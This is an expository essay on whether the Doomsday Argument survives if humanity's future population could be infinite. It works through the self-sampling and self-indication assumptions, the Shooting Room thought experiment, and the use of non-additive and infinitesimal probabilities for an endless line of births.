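# Does the Doomsday Argument fail if humanity's future population could be infinite?

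## The argument, and three ways the future could be boundless

According to the Doomsday Argument, our early place in the order of human births should make us think it more likely that humanity will end soon. The physicist Brandon Carter thought of it first but never published on doomsday as such, according to *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, a later reconstruction of his reasoning. The philosopher John Leslie, working from rumours of how Carter ran the argument, published it in 1989 and became its main defender, especially in his book *The End of the World* (1996).

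Whether the Doomsday Argument fails if humanity's future population could be infinite depends on which of three things "infinite" means. If humanity only becomes vastly numerous, the argument still applies, and larger numbers increase its effect, though Leslie thought that an undecided future would weaken it. If human births never cease, there is no total population to use in the calculation, and Leslie himself allowed that the reasoning might break down. If the universe contains infinitely many civilizations, the ordinary argument fails according to Joshua Knobe, Ken Olum and Alexander Vilenkin, but they replace it with a bleak conclusion about civilizations in general.

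### From a birth rank to a probability

Roughly 60 billion humans have been born so far, so a person alive today has a birth rank, or position in the order of all human births, of about 60 billion. The exact figure depends on how far back one starts counting people as human, but it makes little difference to the argument.

Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, sets out the argument for two model fates of humanity. In the short-lived one, 200 billion humans ever live (N_S), and in the long-lived one, 200 trillion do (N_L), so the ratio between the totals, R, is 1,000. With a steady population of 12 billion and lives of 80 years, the short-lived fate leaves roughly 900 years or a little more, and the long-lived one about 1.3 million. A much smaller population would lengthen both times.

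The calculation begins with a prior, the probability one gives each fate on ordinary evidence about dangers such as wars, asteroids and epidemics, before taking one's birth rank into account. It then needs a likelihood, the probability of having that birth rank if N humans ever live. Someone who regards herself as equally likely to be any of the N gives each rank from 1 to N a probability of 1/N, and any higher rank a probability of zero. A rank of 60 billion thus has a likelihood of one in 200 billion on the short-lived fate and one in 200 trillion on the long-lived fate. Only the ratio of these two likelihoods matters, and it is 1,000 to 1 in favour of the short-lived fate.

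Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The posterior, or revised probability, of the short-lived fate is

P(short | rank) = [P(short) × 1/N_S] / [P(short) × 1/N_S + P(long) × 1/N_L]

which simplifies to

P(short | rank) = P(short) / [P(short) + P(long)/R].

If the prior for the short-lived fate is 10%, the posterior is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 99%. Learning the birth rank multiplies the odds on the short-lived fate by R, from 1:9 to 1,000:9.

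This pattern of inference is unremarkable in an ordinary setting. Nick Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, imagines two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. A coin toss picks an urn, and a ball drawn at random from it is number 7. The draw raises the probability that the urn holds only ten balls from 50% to 99.999%. Advocates of the Doomsday Argument hold that learning one's birth rank is like reading the number on the ball.

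The argument shifts probabilities rather than forecasting an outcome. With R at 1,000, a person whose prior for the short-lived fate was one in a thousand ends at even odds, and a person who began at one in a million ends at only about one in a thousand. Leslie was explicit about this. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, reported that he had raised his estimate of the risk of extinction within five centuries from about 5% to 40%, which multiplies the odds by roughly 13, far less than 1,000. The physicist Richard Gott, who reached a version of the argument independently, at first left priors out altogether, which Bostrom considers a crucial flaw.

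Dennis Dieks, one of the Doomsday Argument's earliest critics, calls it a rather trivial exercise in computing posterior from prior probabilities, one that does not determine what either should be (Dieks 2001). That seems right as a description of the arithmetic. But a person who holds a prior of 10% and accepts the likelihoods cannot dismiss a factor of a thousand. To avoid it, she has to find fault with either the 1/N or the use of her 10% as the number to be multiplied.

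### Random members of what?

The likelihood 1/N rests on the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the assumption that one should reason as if one were a random member of all the observers who actually exist. This means giving each position in history equal probability when one has no reason to favour any of them. It doesn't require believing that we were actually placed in history at random.

Simple cases make SSA look like common sense. In Bostrom's *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* (2002), a hundred prisoners each occupy one of a hundred cells, of which ninety are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident that her own cell is blue. Leslie applies the same reasoning across time. In his example, three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand others receive them in a later one. If you have an emerald and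 do not know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one, because five thousand people will win that bet and three will lose it. So the Doomsday Argument does not fail merely because it compares us with people who live at other times.

In both examples, though, the number of people is known from the start. The Doomsday Argument uses SSA to choose between hypotheses that differ in how many people exist, and that extra step is far more contentious.

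The argument also depends on the reference class, the set of observers of which you treat yourself as a random member. Should it include Neanderthals, or heavily altered descendants? Leslie thought people could choose. Someone curious about the future of two-armed humans could count only those, and someone happy to call our strange descendants human could count them too. Bostrom objects that this freedom leads to contradictory answers. Suppose you are convinced that the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does. Counting yourself among those people gives one posterior for extinction before 2100, and counting yourself among all humans gives another, though the event and your prior for it are the same.

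Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, think the reference class problem is less serious than it looks. They allow a person to run the argument for *Homo sapiens* and for the whole genus *Homo* at once. Each version has a likelihood of 1/N, where N is the total for its own class, and the wider class gives a larger birth rank and so a larger predicted total. They conclude that the choice of class makes no substantive difference provided the class is at least as large as the question being asked, a condition that would exclude the DNA group from questions about humanity as a whole. Their case for this is intuitive, and they leave the formal theory of reference classes to later work. Some choices still matter, since we may have no idea of our rank in a class that includes intelligent aliens.

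### Does existing at all count as evidence?

The most discussed way of stopping the shift is to add a second principle. On the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. The effect on the Doomsday Argument takes two lines to show:

Taking your existence into account: P(N | I exist) ∝ N × P(N)

Then taking your birth rank into account: P(N | rank) ∝ (1/N) × N × P(N) = P(N)

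The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and N is any total large enough to include you. In the example above, SIA first raises the probability of the long-lived fate from 90% to about 99.99%, because a thousand times as many people exist in that case. Taking your birth rank into account then brings it back to 90%.

Dieks raised an objection of this kind in 1992, though Bostrom thinks he did not put it very clearly. Kopf, Krtouš and Page first showed that the cancellation is exact in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994), and Olum defended the idea in full in the paper that supplied the example (journal version 2002). Kopf and colleagues illustrate the cancellation with two roads, one with few houses and one with many. A house picked at random from all the houses is probably on the road with many. But if you then learn that it is the seventh from the north end, the odds return to even, because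 each road has exactly one seventh house. They grant that the doomsday correction is needed if one's prior was already the probability of finding *oneself* in a history with N people. It is unnecessary if the prior was simply the probability that such a history occurs, which they consider the more basic quantity.

Leslie knew the objection and rejected it. He answered that holding a ticket in an ordinary lottery can suggest that the organisers issued many, because the holder would have existed with or without one. We did not exist beforehand, so he thought it a mistake to picture ourselves as "once immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied", whose chances would improve if there were to be more bodies.

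Olum traces the disagreement to the difference between two experiments. In both, an experimenter tosses a coin and fills ten numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. In the first, she draws her subjects at random from a huge pool. Being picked then favours tails by a hundred to one, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms cancels that advantage. In the second, she has decided in advance that you will take part however the coin lands, so being picked is no evidence, and a low room number makes heads about 99% likely. The Doomsday Argument works only if our situation resembles the second experiment. Olum replies that this would require each of us to be bound to exist however history turned out, which is hard to believe of anyone. Leslie's remark about souls does not fully answer this objection, because one can deny both that we waited in a pool and that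 our existence was guaranteed.

SIA also has an awkward consequence. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom describes physicists who are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories. Both fit the existing evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because on SIA the more populous theory is already a trillion times more probable. Olum largely accepts this result but suggests that theories of enormous universes might deserve correspondingly smaller priors. If the choice is between a finite universe and an infinite one, SIA makes the infinite universe certain, so long as it had any appreciable prior probability. Bostrom takes this as a reason to reject SIA, since he thinks the size of the universe is a question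 for science rather than for philosophical reasoning alone.

The dispute continues. Adelstein (2024) argues in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday shift along with stranger inferences, and he finds the presumptuous philosopher much easier to accept. Brewer and colleagues disagree. They include a person's birth rank in the description of who she is, so only one place in history could be hers and her existence contributes no factor of N. If the rank were left out of the description, a factor of N would appear, but learning the rank would then introduce a second 1/N to cancel it, leaving the original 1/N.

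For a reader who fully accepts SIA, there is no doomsday shift in the finite case, whatever the size of humanity's future. The possibility of an infinite population matters most to people who, like Leslie, accept the factor of 1/N but reject the factor of N that would cancel it.

### What might be infinite

Humanity's future could be vast but finite. Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, remarks that if humankind colonized the galaxy, we could easily be among the earliest 0.001% of all humans. In that case N is an ordinary number, and so is 1/N. The same holds for an unbounded future, one that is certain to be finite but has no known upper limit. Similarly, if you toss a coin until it lands tails, you can be sure of stopping eventually, but not within any particular number of tosses. Kopf and colleagues' formulas already cover this case, because their prior is spread over every whole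 number from one upwards. Leslie, Gott and Bostrom all discuss space settlement, and Leslie adds a separate worry about indeterminism, the view that the present state of the world does not yet fix what will happen.

In an infinite future, by contrast, human births never cease, so their total is infinite. Bostrom notes that each person would then be in some sense "infinitely early", and finds it unclear what the argument amounts to. The question mattered to Leslie because he had defended the possibility of an endless afterlife, and he addressed it in *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument* (2008).

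The infinity may instead lie outside humanity, in a universe with infinitely many civilizations. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin address this case. It bears on one of the hidden assumptions that Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996) had already listed, that there are no "outsiders", beings who belong in the reference class but whom the calculation leaves out. The number of humans could still be small, since humanity could die out within two centuries in a universe full of other civilizations. Conversely, humans could be born forever and be the only intelligent life anywhere.

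## Vast but finite futures: space settlement and undecided outcomes

Humanity would be harder to wipe out if it lived around many stars, because a war or an asteroid that ended life on one planet would leave the others untouched. The prospect of settling space may therefore seem to undercut the Doomsday Argument.

The belief that spreading to other planets would secure our future is common. Mogensen, in *Doomsday rings twice*, ascribes it to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Mogensen also cites Leslie, who wrote in 1998 that humanity faced about a century and a half of grave danger but would then have an "excellent chance" of lasting many further millennia. It is harder to find anyone who turned this belief into an objection to the Doomsday Argument. Mark Greenberg, reviewing *The End of the World* in the London Review of Books, instead denied that we can treat ourselves as random samples of the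 species. According to Eastmond, in *The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds*, the physicist Freeman Dyson objected to assigning a prior probability to a birth rank that we already know. Perhaps the closest is a question from the engineer Ronald Bracewell, in Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), about whether thinly populated regions of the Earth would save humanity from extinction by pollution.

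### Would scattered colonies help?

The objection is worth testing even without a well-known advocate. On ordinary evidence, space settlement raises the prior probability of the long-lived fate. It also makes that future far more populous, which raises the ratio R.

The figures in Leslie's 1996 article show how large R could be. About one in ten of the humans born so far are alive now. If humanity colonized the galaxy, perhaps fewer than one in ten million of all humans would have lived when we did. Dividing the first fraction by the second gives an R of about a million. A person who starts out 99% confident of the galactic future would then end up giving it about one chance in 10,000. To end at even odds, she would have to start at a million to one in favour of that future.

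Scattering could in principle justify such odds. If twenty colonies each had an even chance of dying out, and their fates were independent, the chance of losing all twenty would be about one in a million. But some dangers would not be independent. Leslie's article describes an accident in a particle accelerator that tips empty space into a lower energy state, creating a bubble that would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy the whole galaxy. He also mentions the replacement of humans by computers, which might spread from one colony to the next. Suppose the prior probability of a shared disaster early enough to keep the human total small is only one in 10,000. With R at a million, the shift turns that into odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of the disaster.

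A more basic difficulty is that the colonies do not exist yet. However safe they would be, humanity has to survive long enough to found them, and nobody has grounds for putting the odds of that as high as a million to one. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that humanity dies out before settling space, a 25% chance that it founds colonies that soon fail, with ten times as many total births as in the first case, and a 25% chance that it founds colonies that last, with a million times as many. Dividing each prior by the total number of births and rescaling gives a 95% probability of dying out before settlement. If she then learns that any colonies would certainly last, that probability rises to 99.9999%. For anyone who accepts the likelihood of 1/N, safer colonies would mean more humans if we founded them, so our early rank counts more heavily against our ever founding them.

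Leslie uses the prospect of settlement this way in *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010). He contrasts the extremely early position we would have if humanity spread through the galaxy with the fairly ordinary one we would have if it died out soon. People living among well-established colonies would have less to worry about, because they would have direct evidence of how safe the colonies were and their much higher birth ranks would make R smaller for them.

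### A finite total with no upper limit

All these examples compare particular population totals. One might hope to escape the Doomsday Argument by treating the future population as finite but setting no upper limit on it.

Gott's later version of the argument has this form. He adopted a "vague" prior, which gives a total of N people a probability proportional to 1/N. This treats every tenfold range as equally likely: the total is as likely to lie between one trillion and ten trillion as between ten trillion and a hundred trillion. Multiplying by the likelihood of 1/N gives 1/N². Rescaled to add up to one over all totals from the present birth rank n upwards, this becomes

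P(N | n) = n/N²

and the probability that the total is less than some number M is

P(N < M) = 1 − n/M.

Eastmond shows that, under the Doomsday Argument, there is a 90% chance that the total number of humans who will ever live is less than ten times the number born so far. If 60 billion have been born, there is a 90% chance that the total will be below 600 billion and a 99% chance that it will be below six trillion.

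The expected total, meaning the average of all possible totals weighted by their probabilities, is nevertheless infinite. The total has a 90% probability of falling between 60 and 600 billion, a 9% probability of falling between 600 billion and six trillion, and a 0.9% probability of falling in the next tenfold range. Each range is a tenth as likely as the one before, but its totals are ten times as large, so each adds the same amount to the average, about 140 billion. Because there are infinitely many ranges, the average is infinite. The expected total can therefore be infinite even though there is a 90% chance that at most 540 billion more people will be born.

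The vague prior is not a proper probability distribution, because the sum of 1/N over all whole numbers is infinite. Kopf and colleagues do not call it unreasonable, but they think it more natural to apply it to the probability that a history occurs, before SIA multiplies that probability by N. The posterior is then proportional to 1/N, which cannot be rescaled to add up to one, so the calculation yields no prediction.

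The absence of a limit causes no such trouble if the prior is proper, meaning that its probabilities over the finite totals add up to one. After each probability is divided by N, they can be rescaled to add up to one again, and the division always favours smaller totals. The strength of this effect depends on how quickly the prior falls as N grows. Kopf and colleagues examined priors proportional to 1/Nˢ up to some maximum, where a higher s makes large totals less likely from the start. The table applies their formulas with the maximum set at a million times the number of humans born so far, and gives the expected totals as multiples of the number born so far.

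| s | Expected total without the doomsday shift | Expected total with it |
|---|---:|---:|
| −1 | 670,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.5 | 330,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 72,000 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

The shift greatly reduces the expected total only when s lies roughly between 0 and 2. Above 2, the prior already gives large totals so little probability that the birth rank adds little. Below 0, the prior favours huge totals so strongly that the shift barely reduces the expected total. Kopf and colleagues conclude that predicting an early end requires the Doomsday Argument only if s is between 1 and 2. Within that range, raising the maximum does not avoid the prediction. At 1.5, the expected total without the shift grows without limit as the maximum rises, while the expected total with it stays at about three times the number of humans so far.

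### The Shooting Room

Leslie did think that the argument could be weaker if the future is not yet settled. An urn contains a definite number of balls before anyone draws one, but in a radically indeterministic world there may be no fact yet about how many humans will ever live, and so no N for the likelihood 1/N. In passages from his 1996 book quoted in *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, Leslie grants that the urn comparison might then work "only rather poorly", but he insists that the argument would keep considerable force.

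His Shooting Room thought experiment shows why this matters. Ten people enter a room and someone throws two dice. If they show a double six, everyone in the room dies and the game ends. Otherwise the ten leave unharmed and a hundred people enter, then a thousand, with each group ten times as large as the last, until a double six comes up. How worried should you be if you are in the room?

Going by the dice, the risk is 1 in 36, or about 3%. But whenever the game ends, the last group makes up at least 90% of everyone who ever entered, which suggests a risk of 90%. If the third group is the last, for example, 1,000 of the 1,110 entrants die.

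Bartha and Hitchcock (1999), in *The shooting-room paradox and conditionalizing on measurably challenged sets*, conclude that only the argument for 1 in 36 is valid under the standard rules of probability. The argument for 90% fails if the supply of people is limited. Suppose there are enough for only nine groups, the last of a billion. In about 78% of games, no double six appears in nine throws and everyone survives, including the billion. Over many such games, 1 in 36 of all entrants die. The guarantee that 90% of entrants will die holds only if the game can always go on to a bigger group. The number of entrants is then still certain to be finite, as with Gott's prior, but its expected value is infinite, because each new group is ten times larger and almost as likely to be needed. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* treats this infinite expectation as crucial to the puzzle.

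The Doomsday Argument also gives the 90% figure, but without needing an endless supply of people. It assumes that you know which group you are in. If the game ends with your group, the total number of entrants, N, is at most about a tenth of what it would be if the game went on. The likelihood of 1/N is therefore higher if your group is the last, which raises the probability of a double six from 1 in 36 to about 90%. Leslie had to say whether this reasoning was right.

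Leslie said that it depends on the dice. In a related example from the 1996 book, you find yourself in a room with as many people as will have been born before 2150. God has arranged to fill a second room with ninety thousand times as many, unless two dice show a double six. If the dice are radically indeterministic and you know that they are fair, Leslie says, being in the first room gives you no reason to think they landed on double six, and the probability is exactly 1 in 36. But if you have strong reason to suspect that the dice are loaded, being in the first room suggests that they probably landed on double six.

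William Eckhardt, a critic of the Doomsday Argument, turned the Shooting Room into a bet. Each group stakes money that the dice will not show a double six. At least 90% of everyone who ever bets will lose, even though each person was offered a very good bet. By the same reasoning, most humans may live shortly before the end without the end being any more likely to come in our lifetimes. Greenberg illustrates the statistical point by noting that a larger share of Floridians than of Georgians could die each year, even if people of every age were safer in Florida, because a larger share of Floridians are old.

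Leslie replies that we, unlike people who know their dice are fair, have no assurance that humanity's chance of surviving for a given time is "precisely such and such". He therefore thought that the fair dice weakened the Doomsday Argument without destroying it. Hanson (1996), in *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room*, agrees with Leslie that the Shooting Room is a counterexample but thinks Leslie was confused about why. Leslie credited the indeterminism of the dice, which Hanson considers irrelevant.

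### Leslie's own estimate

We can use Leslie's published figures to check how much he thought indeterminism reduced the shift. In his 1996 article, the risk of extinction rose from 5% to just 40%. The full shift would have raised it to 98% if R were only 1,000, and to 99.8% if R were 10,000. The article does not mention indeterminism, so a reader could easily suppose that the ordinary calculation produces 40%.

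The book is slightly more hopeful. Bracewell quotes it as putting the chance of surviving the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves a 30% risk. Quentin Smith asked Leslie about this figure and records the answer in a note in *John Leslie, The End Of The World* (1998). Leslie told him that he had put the risk at 5% before taking the Doomsday Argument into account and 30% afterwards, and that he went no higher because he believed the universe might well be indeterministic to a significant extent.

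How it leads to 30% is less clear. One could get 30% by weighting the full shift at about 26% and no shift at 74%, but that is hard to reconcile with Leslie's view that the argument keeps considerable force even if the world is indeterministic. Bracewell complained that after so much discussion of risk assessment, Leslie merely told readers what he felt inclined to say. Leslie later seems to have conceded more. In 1999 he wrote of people accepting the argument "in a weakened form" because the world is probably indeterministic. In *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument* (2008), he allowed that the argument might not give a strongly pessimistic conclusion in such a world.

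### Undecided, or merely unknown?

Indeterminism probably does not matter this much. Suppose someone threw the dice for the Shooting Room last week and locked the results in a safe. There is now a fact about how many people will enter, but you know no more than you did before. You know that the dice were fair, and that your group would be in the room whether or not the next recorded throw is a double six. If 1 in 36 was the right answer for dice not yet thrown, it is hard to see why recording the throws in advance should raise it to 90%. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* makes a similar point about a universe whose laws are deterministic but whose starting conditions could have been different. Moving all the chance back to the beginning changes nothing, because the answer depends on whether we know the chance of an early end.

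Greenberg's review suggests why the undecided case seemed special to Leslie. If humanity's fate is still open, the people born so far are the same whichever way it goes, and a long future only adds others after them. Your birth rank is then equally likely on either outcome. When Greenberg pressed him on this in a public exchange, Leslie answered that we need consider only the actual course of history, in which a vast future population would still make us "exceptionally early". But this answer seems to apply equally to open and settled futures, so it does not explain why he made an exception for fair, indeterministic dice.

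His other reply, that we do not know the odds, is much stronger, and *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* works out what it is worth. Let x be the chance that a species like ours dies out early, with 200 billion members in all, rather than late, with 200 trillion. We don't know x. If it is 1, everyone in such species has a birth rank within the first 200 billion. If it is 0, only one in a thousand does. In general the proportion is

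1 / (1000 − 999x).

An early birth rank is therefore evidence that x is high. Leslie compared this to being bitten by a dog, which is evidence that the dog tends to bite. The rank affects our estimate of humanity's future only by changing our estimate of x. If we already knew that x was exactly one half, the probability of an early end would stay at 50% whatever our rank.

When x is uncertain but averages one half, the probability of an early end depends on how the uncertainty is distributed. In one simple distribution where values near one half are the most likely, the probability rises from 50% to 66%. If all values are equally likely, it rises to 86%. If x is probably close to either 0 or 1, the probability can reach 97%, and the paper suggests that Carter would have favoured a distribution of this kind. The plain urn calculation raises it to 99.9%. Applying SIA to rival theories about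 x, as well as to outcomes, would cancel even these smaller shifts.

This version is also much less sensitive to the size of the future. Suppose settling the galaxy raises R from 1,000 to a million. In the urn calculation with even starting odds, humanity's chance of a long future falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. If instead every value of x is equally likely, the chance falls from 14% to 7% under the same formula. That chance is roughly 1 divided by the natural logarithm of R, so it shrinks towards zero extremely slowly as the long-lived total grows.

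## A human line that never ends

If the human line never ends, everyone has a birth rank, but no rank is last, so there is no total N from which to calculate the likelihood 1/N. Leslie came to this problem by considering an endless afterlife, one of three kinds of immortality he had argued for in *Immortality Defended* (2007). The Doomsday Argument seems to count against such an afterlife, because a person who will have experiences forever would now be having remarkably early ones. Leslie's *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument* offers a second reply besides indeterminism, which is that such reasoning "may break down when an infinite sequence of experiences is in question".

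This cautious concession concerns the successive experiences of one mind rather than the births of many people. The mathematics is much the same, since one can number the moments of an endless life just as one can number births. But neither kind of endlessness requires the other, because humanity could die out while its members enjoyed endless afterlives, and mortal humans could go on being born forever.

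Leslie seems to have thought earlier that the argument could work for an infinite population. In 2002 Eastmond reported, from private communications, that Leslie and Bostrom had both been willing to give each position in an infinite human race an infinitesimal probability, one greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. Whether the reasoning fails depends on what replaces 1/N.

### Letting the total grow

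The simplest replacement for 1/N is its limit as N grows, which is zero. Suppose someone is 99% confident that humanity will have the larger of two possible totals, and the smaller is 200 billion. If the larger is 200 trillion, learning her birth rank cuts her confidence in it to 9%. If it is 200 quadrillion, her confidence falls to about 0.01%, and in the limit it falls to zero. The Doomsday Argument would then be conclusive against an endless human line, provided that at least one finite total large enough to include us had a prior above zero.

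But the limit is not a probability distribution. For every finite N, the probabilities of the ranks add up to one. In the limit, each probability is zero and so is their sum, even though a person in an endless line is certain to have some rank. Eastmond retells an anecdote in which Einstein gives his students a similar puzzle: life is finite and time is infinite, so the probability that he is alive today is zero, yet he is alive. Einstein answered that one should not ask for probabilities after the fact. Eastmond rejects this because we learn something when we find out our rank, and how much we learn depends on how probable that rank was beforehand. He thinks the mistake is assigning equal probabilities to all the ranks in an infinite line.

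The limit also removes one of the best reasons for trusting the Doomsday Argument. In any finite history, about nine-tenths of people would be right to say that the total is less than ten times their own rank, and only the earliest tenth would be wrong. Brewer and colleagues regard such unlucky positions as a normal hazard of statistics. Their example is someone born in Monaco who knows nothing else about the populations of countries. Starting from a flat prior, she would assign a 75% probability to Monaco having more people than the United States. She would be badly wrong, but few people are misled this way because only about four in a million are born in Monaco.

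If the human line never ends, each person has finitely many predecessors and infinitely many successors. The human with birth rank 60 billion and the human with a rank a trillion times higher both come after a vanishing share of humanity. Nobody lives near the middle or in the last tenth, so there is no typical position for us to have missed. Anyone who predicted that the total number of humans would be less than ten times their own rank would be wrong.

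*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) raises a related objection to Gott's version of the argument. If N has no bound, assuming that our position is typical should not allow any prediction, yet Gott obtains one. This is partly because his formula, n/N², assigns all the probability to finite values of N, so he has already assumed that humanity will end.

### Equal chances for every rank

Under the standard rules, no probability distribution can treat every rank in an endless line alike. Bartha and Hitchcock give a short proof. Suppose that every rank has the same probability, k. If k is zero, the probabilities add up to zero, and if k is greater than zero, they add up to infinity. In neither case do they add up to one, as they must. The proof relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities.

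SSA requires equal probabilities, so it gives no answer for an endless line, which leaves Bayes' rule without one of its likelihoods. This is probably the clearest way the reasoning might fail. Our birth rank would count neither for nor against an endless future, because the comparison would be undefined.

One could restore the comparison by giving up equality. For example, choose a number K and give rank i in an endless line the probability

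K / [(i + K − 1)(i + K)].

These probabilities add up to one, and half of the total falls on the first K ranks. If K is 60 billion, the likelihood of our rank is about one in 240 billion on an endless line and one in 200 billion on the short-lived fate, so learning our rank favours the short-lived fate by a factor of only 1.2. But if K is 60 trillion, the factor is about 300. Assuming that the line is endless doesn't determine K, and it would be cheating to choose 60 billion because it is our own rank.

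Unequal weights also face a more general objection. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* applies it to the players of Leslie's game, but it works for births too. If 600 billion people who do not know their ranks all use the formula with K at 60 billion, each will think she has an even chance of being among the first 60 billion, and so will regard a one-dollar bet on it at even odds as fair. If they all take the bet, at most 60 billion can win, so the group is certain to lose at least 480 billion dollars. The paper treats such a guaranteed loss as a sign of irrationality when the members of the group regard one another as peers, as people who did not know their ranks presumably would.

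Eastmond argued from the infinite case that an endless conscious life is impossible even in principle. Finding yourself at one of N equally likely moments of your life gives you log₂ N bits of information, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to pick out that moment. In an endless life, the number of bits would exceed every finite number. But there are more infinite strings of bits than there are moments to match them with, which Eastmond took to be a contradiction. He also concluded that no ordinary computer could be conscious, because one could always make a conscious computer program repeat for ever.

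This draws too strong a conclusion from a puzzle about probability. If we cannot give every moment an equal chance, the natural conclusion is that we should not try. Parents could go on having children for ever, even if those children could not assign a probability to their place in the sequence.

### Changing the rules of probability

According to Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected countable additivity because he thought it wrongly forbids a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets. If probabilities have to add up only over finite lists, each ticket can have a probability of zero while the whole lottery has a probability of one. Every rank in an endless line can then also have a probability of zero. Finding yourself at a particular rank therefore favours any finite rival over the endless line, as it did in the limit, but this time a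 proper theory supports the result.

The theory has problems of its own. According to the "Dutch Book" argument for countable additivity, a bookmaker can offer someone who breaks the rule a collection of bets that each seem fair but together guarantee a loss. Howson also points to a paradox found by the mathematician Lester Dubins. Someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she picks a whole number by a method that gives 1 a probability of a half, 2 a quarter, 3 an eighth and so on. If it lands tails, she uses de Finetti's lottery. Any number she announces had a positive probability after heads and zero probability after tails, so on hearing it you must become certain that the coin landed heads. You know before you hear the number that you will become certain of heads, yet you now think heads and tails are equally likely.

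The Doomsday Argument leads to the same paradox when it compares an endless line with finite totals of every size. Suppose you have forgotten your birth rank and are 99% confident that humanity will never end. Whatever rank you learn, you will become certain that humanity will end. Ordinary evidence does not work this way. In *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom uses an "amnesia chamber" to show why the finite argument is more respectable. The occupant does not know her rank and is choosing between a small total and a large one. Because a rank above the small total would prove the large one correct, a low rank has to count in favour of the small one. If the finite totals have no upper limit, however, no rank could prove that the line is endless, so no possible discovery balances the shift towards an end.

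Infinitesimal probabilities seem easier to accept than probabilities of zero, because they are slightly larger. Eastmond wrongly dismissed them as "mathematically untenable", arguing that they can be defined only over continuous sets, such as the points on a line, whereas humans form a discrete set. Bartha and Hitchcock had already given a counterexample in 1999, using nonstandard analysis, which adds infinitely large and infinitely small numbers to the ordinary ones. They choose an infinitely large whole number m and give each place in a discrete, endless list a probability of 1/m, in such a way that the whole list has a probability of one. They use this only as a tool for reaching ordinary probabilities, much as mathematicians use imaginary numbers to prove theorems about real ones, and they do not commit themselves to infinitesimal degrees of belief.

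*Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) later made the method more general. It defines a probability as the size of one set divided by the size of another. Its way of counting gives infinite sets sizes that can be divided. These probabilities match the ordinary ones where those exist. In an endless series of coin tosses, for instance, the probability that n chosen tosses come out in a specified way is still 1/2ⁿ.

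The size of an infinitesimal is partly arbitrary, which is a drawback. Mathematicians can extend the real numbers in many ways, and *Infinitesimal Probabilities* notes that none of these is canonical. Bartha and Hitchcock could also have picked a different m. The choice matters when comparing two endless futures, one with ten times as many births per century as the other. If m is the same for both, our rank favours neither, but if m is ten times larger for the future with more births, our rank favours the other by ten to one.

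But the choice makes no difference when an endless line competes with a finite one, because 1/m is smaller than 1/N for every finite N. Someone who starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of an endless line over a total of 200 billion people ends with odds of 99 × 200 billion / m, which is still infinitesimal. Infinitesimals therefore repair the mathematics, but the argument still counts overwhelmingly against an endless human future. This means the view that Eastmond attributes to Leslie fits badly with Leslie's later suggestion that the argument may break down. Insisting on countable additivity would have supported that suggestion better.

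### Existence as evidence for infinity

SIA, by contrast, makes an endless human line certain unless its prior probability was zero, just as it favours an infinite universe over a finite one. Bostrom reports that this was one of Leslie's favourite objections to SIA. Suppose the occupant of the amnesia chamber knows that a random process produced all the observers in the world, and that it was extremely unlikely to produce infinitely many. On SIA, she should still be certain that it produced infinitely many.

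Bostrom considered several replies. One is to limit very large shifts, but he could not see how to do this without violating basic Bayesian principles. Another is that infinity also causes trouble elsewhere, as in Pascal's wager, where an infinite reward outweighs every finite consideration. A third is to agree with the philosopher David Lewis that all possible worlds exist, in which case we should have expected infinitely many observers anyway. Bostrom judged the problem very serious for SIA, but not conclusive.

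Bartha and Hitchcock's work on the Shooting Room gives an example of this pull towards infinity. The game ends when the dice show a double six, so the probability that it never ends is zero. But if the population is infinite and everyone is equally likely to have any place in the queue, learning that you have entered the room, but not in which round, raises that probability to 157/162, or about 97%. This happens because each new group in their version is nine times as large as all the earlier groups combined, while the chance of going on to another round is 35 in 36. Most of your chance of getting in therefore comes from games that last as long as possible.

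The usual formula cannot produce this figure, because it divides by the probability of entering the room, which is either zero or undefined. Bartha and Hitchcock instead use a limit, which they illustrate with a dart thrown at random at a square. The dart has zero probability of landing exactly on the line across the middle, but if it did, the chance that it hit the left half of the line would surely be one half. One can confirm this by widening the line into a thin strip and calculating the probability in the ordinary way. The result stays at one half as the strip narrows.

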